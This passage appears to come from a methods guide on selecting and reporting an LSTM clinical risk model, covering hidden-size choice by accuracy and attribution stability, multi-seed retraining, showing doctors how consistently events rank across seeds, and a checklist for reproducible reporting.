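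| Hidden size | Validation AUC | Overlap with planted codes | Correlation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.861 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.874 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 32 | 0.876 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 0.877 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

The first rule removes size 8, although its attributions are the most stable, and the second removes size 64, although it is the most accurate. Size 16 is then chosen over size 32. Stability is considered last because a model can be perfectly stable and wrong, or stable only because it is too simple.

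The best of several correlations tends to be an overestimate, so the team should retrain size 16 with ten new seeds and measure everything again on untouched test data. Sharma and colleagues did something similar with their genetic models, choosing the architecture by its validation likelihood averaged over five seeds and then checking it with five more. The whole protocol takes 50 training runs, which is feasible for a small LSTM but not for a large language model.

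The team deploys one of the ten final models and should choose it without looking at its attributions, for example by taking the first seed. Beside each event's score, the doctor sees how many of the ten models rank that event in their top three. If the infarction is in the top three in nine models and pneumonia in five, the doctor knows that pneumonia's ranking depends a good deal on the seed.

A report on such a model should let another team repeat the work and judge how far to trust the scores. It should include:

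- the training settings, the seeds, and every configuration tried, including the rejected ones;
- the attribution method and software version, the output explained, the background rows and how the team drew them, or the LRP rules, $\epsilon$ and the share of relevance lost;
- accuracy for each seed, with the margin within which the team treated models as equivalent;
- model variation and explainer noise as separate figures, with the measure and the number of runs behind each;
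- the overlap with planted codes and the rate of false alarms, next to the values for random scores;
- results for all test patients, with their spread, and an explanation of how the team selected any individual patients it shows.
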